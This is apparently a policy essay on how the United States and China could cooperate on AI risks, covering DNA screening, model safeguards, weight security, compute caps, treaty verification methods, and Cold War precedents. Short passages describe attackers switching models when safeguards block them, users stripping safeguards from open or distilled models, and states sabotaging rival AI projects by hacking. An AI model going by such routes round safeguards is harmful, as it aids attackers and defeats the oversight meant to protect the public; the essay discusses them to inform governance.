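Rival states have found it easier to agree on measures against people who work for neither side. In April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Shortly before, a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed as having sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. China voted in favour after the sponsors removed a passage on intercepting shipments.

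The resolution binds every UN member to three main obligations. States must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring or using such weapons. They must also control the relevant materials by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports.

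The resolution requires little of the great powers. It doesn't limit their arsenals, lets each government write its own laws and provides for no inspectors. A Security Council committee collects reports on what states have done and matches states that need help with possible donors, but it can't punish anyone.

About 185 of the 193 UN members have filed at least one report, although many were years late. The committee's reviews have found more gaps in controls on biological materials than on nuclear ones, and some poorer states lack the staff to enforce the laws they have passed. Laws also do little where a government has lost control of its territory. Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in Iraq and Syria in 2015. Nobody knows how many groups the resolution has stopped, because there is no record of plots that were never started.

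American and Chinese cooperation against ordinary crime has been less steady. Bucknall and colleagues cite agreements between the two countries to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. But when American prosecutors moved in October 2025 to seize about $15 billion in bitcoin from the alleged head of a Cambodian scam network, a Chinese government cybersecurity centre responded by alleging that American state hackers had stolen the coins years earlier. Both governments were pursuing the man, and Cambodia sent him to China, not the United States, in January 2026.

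### What an AI counterpart would contain

A resolution on AI could also leave the details to national law. It would probably need four elements:

| Measure | What states would require | What an exchange of details could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Sellers check orders and customers | Which dangerous orders get through |
| Model safeguards | Developers block and watch for dangerous uses | Ways round the safeguards |
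| Protection of weights | Developers guard their most capable models | Weak points in their security |
| Threat reports | Companies and governments warn of attacks | How investigators detect hackers |

DNA screening is the most promising area for cooperation because it deals with a physical product. Some companies make DNA to order, and a terrorist who got advice from an AI model might still need to buy from one of them. Many large suppliers already compare orders with lists of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, but others don't. Outsiders can check compliance by placing test orders, without seeing any company's secrets. In a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for parts of the 1918 influenza virus, so voluntary screening leaves large gaps.

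Many countries also need to have the same model safeguards, because attackers look for the weakest. Anthropic reports that Z.ai staff tried to extract hacking skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. Criminals can switch models in the same way. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO, but blocking it helps only if other capable models also refuse.

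It is awkward for rival states to cooperate on protecting model weights, because good security keeps out foreign spies as well as criminals. A government that hopes to steal its rival's models has a reason to want them poorly guarded. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, sets out five levels of security, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable states. An international minimum set at a middle level could stop most criminal groups without keeping out top intelligence agencies. Governments might find that acceptable, though they would not say so publicly.

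The new US-China incident channel is meant to carry warnings of accidents, but states can also share threat reports. The safest reports to share list the internet addresses and malicious files that a criminal group is using. Defenders can block these at once, and the lists are of little use to anyone else.

### Open-weight models and dangerous details

Open-weight models would be the hardest part of any such agreement. Anthropic found the cases described here because it could see how people were using Claude, and it could then ban their accounts. If a criminal downloads a model and runs it on private computers, nobody else can see the requests or cut off access. A resolution requiring safeguards could be enforced against companies that host models, but it would have little effect on copies already in circulation.

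Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic's research found that the student can gain such abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about those subjects, and the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. If the student's developer publishes the weights, criminals get the abilities too. The developer could add its own safeguards, but users can often remove them.

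One partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and found that the resulting models were much harder to retrain to help with such weapons. The models could still use the information if somebody supplied it in a request. Filtering is less suitable for preventing hacking, because hacking skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

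A ban on publishing the most capable weights would be more effective, but it would fall mainly on Chinese companies, which win users by giving models away. Treasury Secretary Bessent instead said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports. A lead may help defenders find flaws first, but it does not stop criminals from using a model a few months behind.

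Even governments that agree on the threat may not want to describe it to each other. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons can leak sensitive security information to a partner. Hacking raises the same problem. If the United States explained a newly found software flaw so that Chinese hospitals could fix it, Chinese spies could use it against American hospitals that had not yet fixed it. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and American officials suspect that its intelligence services see the reports. The United States also keeps some flaws secret for its own spies to use.

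Biologists have found a way to share some dangerous details safely. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, they told the software's makers and helped them improve it. A non-profit organisation in Geneva now decides who may see the sensitive data. American and Chinese DNA suppliers could both use such a system. A similar system for software flaws would be harder to set up, because the intelligence agencies that know the most about these flaws have little interest in seeing them fixed.

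## Limits on developing the most capable AI, and how to verify them

Safeguards, DNA screening and guarded weights deal with a dangerous model after a company has built it. A more ambitious agreement would stop companies from building or releasing some frontier models. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate one, but the idea has gained support within the industry. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

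### What the proposals would limit

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

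This cap is very strict, since the leading models of 2023 already used at least ten times as much compute. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train better ones on a large scale. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. The United States and China would run the treaty through a joint council and pressure other countries to join.

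Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), suggests laws that include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. A speed limit is more flexible than a cap on compute but harder to specify, because governments would need to agree on how to measure progress.

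Other proposals would restrict a model only if it proved dangerous. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) recommends a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. A rule could also restrict a model's release instead of its training, for instance by setting a binding threshold for dangerous capability.

The US government has so far preferred self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Three days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

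Most supporters of a limit expect it to end one day. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole agreement. It suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the cap. A state could leave in an emergency with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. This would give the others time to respond before a newcomer overtook them.

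### The case for a treaty

The case for a treaty is that a superintelligent system outside human control could harm everyone, including the country that built it. Suppose *p* is the chance that the builder loses control. Let W be its gain if it keeps control, L its loss if it doesn't, and R its payoff from a treaty that holds. Building the system in secret is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p) × W − p × L > R

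If W is 10, L is 100 and R is 3, a government would want to cheat only if it put *p* below about 6%. A government that puts the risk at 10% would comply even if nobody could catch it cheating, while one that puts it at 2% would want to cheat. Each side would still need to check on the other, because it couldn't be sure that its rival was equally worried.

The main disagreement is over the size of *p*. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but even a few per cent would be a very large risk to take with everyone's lives. Governments restrict nuclear power plants over far smaller risks.

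Supporters want a treaty because no country can solve the problem alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. They acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead and some of the benefits of AI, and would risk leaking secrets. They also acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it.

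### The case for an American lead

Some people who take the dangers seriously still think an American lead is safer than a treaty. A company that is well ahead can delay a release to fix a problem, while one in a close race may feel it can't. If China secretly broke a treaty, an authoritarian government might end up with the most powerful AI in the world. Amodei therefore calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, and wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China about safety.

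The short American lead is a problem for this argument. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. But Finke puts the lead at around seven months, so the United States could not slow down alone for that long and stay ahead. It would have to widen its lead first or persuade China to slow down too.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, allies and logistics. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, it would be less clear that any government could control it.

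A lead may also make agreement harder. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle trade unless China agrees to a deal that limits both sides. The threat might work, but China could retaliate, since it has already used its minerals to force Washington to suspend one technology control.

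### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that builds superintelligence will either be able to dominate its rivals with it or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten its rivals, so they have a reason to sabotage the project, for example by hacking it. If every state expects sabotage, none will try to race ahead.

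This form of restraint has the great advantage of requiring no trust. The United States and China already break into each other's networks, and neither would have to admit inspectors or sign an agreement. The threat could also protect a treaty by deterring states from leaving it.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is easy to detect. With AI, a government might not notice that a rival had found a much better training method, or might attack a harmless project by mistake. Sabotage may also achieve little, since a company can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. Bombing the data centre would cause a longer delay but could start a war.

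Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, governments will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and so should try to make the situation more stable. This is a good argument for agreeing in advance on which projects would provoke an attack, but it doesn't show that an attack would succeed or that the victim would not retaliate. Deterrence also requires much of the same information as a treaty, because a state has to know what its rival is building.

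### What Chinese officials and experts want

China's official position supports human control of AI but opposes restrictions that hold China back. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that people should always remain in control of AI and that all countries have an equal right to develop it. The initiative also objected to exclusive groups and barriers that obstruct countries' AI development. Chinese officials do not appear to have proposed a numerical limit on training.

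Some Chinese scientists have gone further. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists called for red lines that states could verify.

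A cap on compute might suit China better than its officials' general statements suggest. The United States has far more chips, so an equal cap would hold back American companies more. Inspections would probably be harder for Beijing to accept, because outsiders currently know less about Chinese laboratories.

### Checking a limit step by step

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and set out six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, three based on devices in or around the chips and three that depend on people. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. A Lawfare article building on their findings concludes that verification is possible but not trivial.

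| Method | What it catches | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and sites | Chips missing from a country's accounts | Where data centres are and how powerful they are | Could start with sales records, but smuggling leaves gaps |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Little that foreign spies can't already find | Works for large sites, poor for small ones |
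| Security features in chips | Forbidden work on known chips | Possibly models, data and code | Some features exist, but states could probably defeat them |
| Network taps and power meters | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Possibly models, data and code | Mostly untested for this purpose |
| Visits by inspectors | Hidden equipment and altered chips | Site security and business secrets | Familiar from arms control |
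| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and banned research | Whatever the staff know | Available now, but with uncertain results |

**Declaring chips and data centres.** Each government would list its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would compare the list with manufacturers' production and sales records. If a country had bought 500,000 chips and declared 450,000, it would have to account for the rest. This is much easier than counting ordinary computers because chip production is concentrated in a few factories. But the records would miss many smuggled chips, and inspectors would also need access to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

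**Finding undeclared sites.** A state can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists satellite images, heat and patterns of electricity use among the possible clues. How well they work depends on the cap. This table shows roughly how many H100 chips a cheating state would need to reach each cap in 100 days, if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed and drew 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling:

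| Cap (operations) | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

A low cap gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder to verify. A site that draws 400 megawatts is very hard to hide, but one that draws 0.4 megawatts could pass for a large supermarket. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not be enough to verify a cap of 10^24 operations. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to locate existing chips and ban even small unmonitored clusters. Under the same assumptions, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

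**Checking what known chips do.** A company might declare that its chips are answering customers' questions while it secretly uses them to train a new model. Inspectors could ask the company to record its work in small segments. They would then pick some at random and rerun them on a computer that both governments trust. If the results differed from the record, the record would be false. If 1% of the segments were false, checking 100 of them would catch the company 63% of the time, and checking 300 would catch it 95% of the time.

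The company could also leave the forbidden work out of its records. Power meters would help show whether the declared work accounted for all the electricity the chips used. Devices on the cables between chips could check whether the data matched the declared task. The trusted computer would report only whether the company had complied, which could ease the transparency-security trade-off. But both governments would have to be sure that it wasn't leaking anything else.

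Security features inside the chips could provide the most detailed record, but China would have to trust chips designed by American companies, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around both these features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

A rule about releasing models also requires checking that the model released is the one that was tested. Otherwise a company could test a harmless model and release a different one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes the authenticity of test results among the things an agreement might have to verify. A digital fingerprint of the weights could show that the tested and released models were the same without revealing the weights.

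**Asking people.** Large AI projects need many skilled staff, and any of them might report a violation. Inspectors could also interview researchers separately and look for contradictions in their accounts. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so interviewing them is practical. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. It would probably work less well in China, where an employee who informed a foreign body about a state project would face severe punishment.

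With today's tools, two rivals could be fairly confident that neither had a huge secret data centre, but much less sure what the known ones were computing. The devices needed to check this are still missing and could take years to develop and test, which is a reason to start joint research early, despite the risk of sabotage or leaks.

### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A cap on compute weakens as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years. A cheating state could then train it in 100 days with about 11,000 H100 chips drawing 15 megawatts, rather than 290,000 chips drawing 400 megawatts.

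Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors, so the historical average may understate the current pace. A cap would slow some of this work, since researchers need compute to test new methods, but would not stop it.

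Governments could lower the cap each year to compensate, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The alternative is to restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how states might check such a ban, but leaves open exactly which research they should prohibit. A better algorithm can be a few lines of code, which satellites cannot detect. Rules against publishing it would also be hard to reconcile with academic freedom.

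Distributed training creates a different problem because it spreads the work over many sites. It does this by reducing the constant exchange of data between chips. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and only occasionally combine the results, so they exchange about 500 times less data. A year later the American company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a fairly small model on machines on three continents.

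With such methods, a state could divide 29,000 chips among 29 buildings that each drew only 1.4 megawatts. The sites would still have to send large amounts of data to one another, and more people would know about the project. Distributed training therefore makes satellites less useful and makes whistleblowers and records of chip sales more important.

### The Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

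In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN for the control of nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous operations, from uranium mines to reactors, and no great power could veto punishing a violator. The United States would give up its few bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it went no further.

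Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan. It asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its research while the Americans still had the bomb. But as David Holloway shows in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin had made a Soviet bomb a top priority in August 1945, and he was unlikely to stop for any inspection scheme. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the plan for lessons about AI in 2021, found that radical proposals can win broad support in the face of extreme danger, but the support may be shallow or cynical.

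The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 avoided the dispute over inspections by not requiring any. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the great powers have a veto. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for such weapons.

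The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Satellite images had shown suspicious buildings, but Western governments learned what went on inside them, and the scale of the programme, only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

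### Missiles, test explosions and nuclear safeguards

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the best example of inspections that rivals designed together. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. At the Soviet factory in Votkinsk, the Americans used an X-ray machine to scan large containers, because a permitted missile looked much like a banned one. They scanned only part of the missile, so they could tell the two apart without seeing the whole design. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

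In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty stalled because American officials doubted that they could measure explosions reliably enough to catch violations. They wanted to place a cable near each bomb and measure how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable, while Soviet officials preferred to measure the tremors from a distance. The two governments compared these methods in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In 1990 they agreed on detailed rules for checking the limit, and the treaty took effect that December.

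The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons, but required all other members to renounce them and accept safeguards by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the nuclear states promised to give them access to peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors count nuclear material, compare the totals with each plant's records, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits.

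The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted although many countries consider it unfair. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but about nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's safeguards missed a secret Iraqi programme at undeclared sites, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then introduced broader inspections, but states can choose whether to accept them.

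### Which precedent AI resembles most

Scholars disagree partly because they compare different parts of AI with the earlier technologies. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, much as bombs need scarce uranium or plutonium. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) therefore compares the IAEA's methods with possible checks on AI one by one. Vaynman and Volpe instead expect AI to fall in their dead zone, alongside biology.

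Nuclear arms control is the better comparison for a high cap on compute in the next few years. The comparison with biological weapons becomes more accurate as algorithms improve and fewer chips are needed. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a ban can fail when a state can hide the work inside civilian science and nobody has the right to inspect it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could also be a model for how the two leading powers, the United States and China, deal with other countries. They could keep their frontier models under agreed limits and offer other countries access in return for safeguards. But the treaty isn't a model for a deal between the two of them, because neither will accept the AI equivalent of being a state without nuclear weapons. China denounced the treaty for years and joined only in 1992, as one of the recognised nuclear powers.

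A bargain between the United States and China to limit frontier AI would most resemble the Baruch Plan of 1946. The country in the lead doesn't want to give up its advantage until it trusts the inspections, and the other doesn't want to stop while it is behind. But China is only months behind in AI, whereas the first Soviet bomb came four years after the American one, so an equal limit would be less one-sided now than in 1946. The two governments could also test monitoring devices together on an ordinary cluster of chips before either agrees to any limit, much as the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions in 1988.

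## Whether conflict in one area spoils cooperation in another

Joint tests of monitoring devices would take years, and in that time the United States and China would almost certainly quarrel over Taiwan, trade or chips. The tests could continue only if both governments kept them separate from those quarrels.

American presidents have disagreed about whether conflict in one area spoils cooperation in another. In February 1969 Richard Nixon, who had just taken office, wrote to senior officials that the previous administration had tried to insulate its agreements with the Soviet Union from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought rivals couldn't cooperate for long in one place while confronting each other in another. He and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, set out to tie the issues together, a policy known as linkage.

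People who favour keeping cooperation separate from conflict argue that a shared danger remains however angry the two sides are about something else. Sceptics reply that if one side values an agreement more, the other can threaten to end it.

A hypothetical example shows what linkage can do. Two states have a warning channel and want to limit the training of frontier models. A state keeps an agreement if it would lose more from the agreement's collapse than it would gain by breaking it.

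| | Gain from breaking it | Loss if it collapses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning channel alone | 1 | 5 | Holds |
| Training limit alone | 6 | 4 | Fails |
| Both, linked | 7 | 9 | Both hold |
| Both, linked, in a crisis | 10 | 9 | Both fail |

If breaking either agreement ends both, states have more reason to keep the training limit, because breaking it would also lose them the channel. Linking the two can therefore make an ambitious agreement possible, but it also puts a safe one at risk. If a crisis raises the gain from breaking the limit from 6 to 9, the states also lose the channel, which would have survived by itself.

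### Talks that China suspended

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), published on 5 August, lists China's eight responses. China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States and suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, illegal migration, cross-border crime and legal assistance. Climate change threatens both countries, but that did not prevent China from suspending cooperation on it.

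The suspensions were temporary. Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks in November 2022, but the military talks came back only in 2024. Talks between theatre commanders were the last to resume, after 25 months. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi praised joint work on drugs and the repatriation of illegal immigrants in November 2026. Cooperation in both areas had been suspended in 2022.

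China also made a new agreement during the freeze. Three weeks after announcing the countermeasures, it agreed to let American inspectors examine the audits of Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges. Many of those companies would otherwise have faced expulsion from the exchanges. China seems to have cut off work that Washington wanted while protecting what it needed itself. That is a bad sign for the AI incident channel, which the United States proposed (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

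On 17 July 2024 China said it was holding off on further nuclear arms talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries had held one round the previous November, their first formal dialogue on the subject in almost five years, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four arms packages that Washington had announced since that round, worth about $1 billion in total.

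Taiwan may not have been the only reason for the freeze. China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States and has long resisted talks that might limit or expose it, so the arms sales could have been a convenient excuse. Biden and Xi still affirmed human control over nuclear launches four months later, a step that required no further meetings or disclosure.

### What survived in the Cold War

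The United States and the Soviet Union had equally bitter quarrels, with mixed effects on their cooperation:

| Year | Quarrel | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia | Talks on nuclear arms started over a year late |
| 1972 | The United States mined North Vietnam's harbours | The Moscow summit and its arms agreements went ahead within three weeks |
| 1975 | A trade agreement collapsed | The Apollo-Soyuz space flight went ahead |
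| 1979 | Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan | The US Senate never approved a new arms treaty, but both sides mostly kept to its limits until 1986 |
| 1981 | Poland imposed martial law | The United States let a space agreement lapse the next year |

Work already under way usually survived conflict in other areas, while new agreements were more likely to stall. The best-known example is Apollo-Soyuz, a joint space flight that Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, approved in May 1972. Engineers from both countries developed a docking system that worked with either side's spacecraft, partly so that one country could rescue the other's crew. In January 1975 the Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement with the United States, and in April its ally North Vietnam captured Saigon. An American and a Soviet spacecraft still docked in orbit on 17 July.

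The flight is weaker evidence than it first appears that cooperation in one area can survive conflict in another, because it resulted from better relations. When relations worsened, the two countries abandoned their plans for a second joint mission.

### What Nixon and Kissinger tried to trade

Nixon and Kissinger wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, Soviet restraint in the Middle East and secure access to West Berlin. In return, they could offer arms talks, grain, loans and lower tariffs. Kissinger handled much of this privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, so the same two people could weigh a concession on one subject against one on another. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger credits this channel with agreements on Berlin, missile defence and a five-year freeze on additional offensive missiles.

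Berlin was the clearest success. The Soviet Union wanted West Germany to ratify a treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders, and West Germany refused until Moscow guaranteed access to West Berlin. The two demands were similarly important, and each side could wait for the other to deliver. The four powers responsible for Berlin reached an agreement in September 1971.

Linkage achieved much less in Vietnam. Moscow had limited control over North Vietnam and little wish to abandon an ally. Nixon also found it hard to use arms talks as a reward, because Congress and many of his own officials were keen to start them. He began the talks in November 1969 without getting the Soviet help he wanted.

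The 1972 US-Soviet trade deal failed because Congress changed the terms. In October of that year, the Soviet Union agreed to repay part of its wartime debt, and the Nixon administration promised to seek normal tariffs for Soviet goods. Mainly to help Soviet Jews, Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then proposed denying normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration.

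Kissinger, by then secretary of state, objected to this "sudden" linkage after the fact, according to JTA's *Kissinger Says Settlement on Soviet Emigration Issue is Within Sight*. In October 1974 he and Jackson exchanged letters setting out a compromise in which the Soviet Union would get trade benefits and credits in return for not hampering emigration (JTA's *Kissinger Appeals to Congress*). But Congress also set a low limit on the credits, and Moscow rejected the whole arrangement. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, although the fall had started before the law passed.

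JTA's *Kissinger; Dire Consequences if Congress Erects Trade Barriers Against USSR* (1974) records Kissinger's warning that détente, the easing of tensions between the superpowers, could collapse if Congress kept the trade barriers against the Soviet Union. The barriers stayed, but arms talks continued for years. Linkage, which makes cooperation in one area depend on conduct in another, also failed as a threat. When the Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola's civil war, President Gerald Ford ruled out stopping grain sales, which American farmers wanted to keep.

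### Chip controls and military AI in November 2026

The latest evidence for separation comes from eleven days in November 2026:

- **10 November:** Treasury Secretary Bessent says that the two countries will compete over AI while cooperating on its risks.
- **16 November:** The US Commerce Department extends its chip controls to remote access.
- **17 November:** China's commerce ministry says the rule departs from the two leaders' consensus and threatens countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).
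- **19 November:** The rule takes effect, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.
- **20 November:** Bessent announces the understanding on military AI.

Before this, the United States and China had also reached agreements within weeks of one of them tightening export controls. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 China tightened export controls on drones and took other measures against American restrictions. Seven weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel. In December 2024 the two governments renewed a science agreement less than two weeks after Washington had tightened its chip controls. They did so partly by limiting the agreement to basic research, which excluded sensitive technologies such as AI.

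The November case can't show much by itself, because the understanding cost both sides so little. Suppose that an observer thinks it equally likely that the two governments can or cannot keep AI safety separate from their quarrels. If they can, the chance of such an understanding after a new chip rule might be 90%. If they can't, it might still be 60%, since both leaders wanted something to announce. The observer's confidence in separation should then rise from 50% to:

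(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

A treaty with inspections would be much better evidence. If states had a 50% chance of signing one when they keep conflict in one area separate from cooperation in another, and a 10% chance when they don't, a signed treaty would raise the observer's confidence that they keep the two separate to 83%.

Even 60% may be too high. Xinhua reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but its account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. China could still retaliate over chips. It may be waiting to see what happens to the trade truce, which Ng reports will expire on 10 January 2027.

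The separation is partly deliberate. US Trade Representative Greer said that the September talks excluded controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, although Stanciuc notes that these controls were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. But Curi and Caputo (2026) describe in *Scoop* how the same officials discuss AI, trade and rare earths in the same meetings. This gives AI safety the attention of powerful people, but if the trade truce collapses, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue may stop meeting.

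### Trading chips for safety

The United States could tie chip exports to AI safety, for example by licensing sales of more powerful chips to China if China let outsiders test its frontier models before release.

Supporters can argue that safety talks alone offer China little, while it has complained about the chip controls for years. The controls will also give Washington less leverage as Huawei's chips improve, so it might get more in return for relaxing them now. Both governments have already used technology controls in bargaining. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the return of Nvidia's H20 chip to the Chinese market was part of a deal on rare earth magnets.

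The main objection is that China could keep the chips after breaking its promises. The extra compute would also help Chinese companies build the models that the commitments were supposed to make safer. And if Washington rewarded China for precautions it should want anyway, Beijing might learn to withhold other precautions until it was rewarded for them too.

Selling the chips in batches would limit the first problem. Suppose the deal covers 400,000 chips in eight equal quarterly batches, and the United States needs two quarters to notice a violation and stop deliveries. China would get 100,000 chips after it began to cheat, compared with up to 400,000 if they all arrived at the start. It would still keep the chips delivered earlier, and the United States might never detect some violations.

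China may not want the chips enough to give much in return. AsiaOne reports that Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip China can buy under licence. Chipmaking machines would be more tempting, but allowing their sale would be a much larger concession because they would help China produce its own chips for years.

At present the case against a broad bargain is stronger, because the United States would give up something lasting for promises it can't reliably check. Under a narrower deal, it could supply chips only to data centres that accepted monitoring, much as some countries supply reactors under nuclear safeguards. The condition would then apply to the chips themselves. But China would have to trust the monitoring devices, and its regulators are already suspicious of Nvidia's chips.

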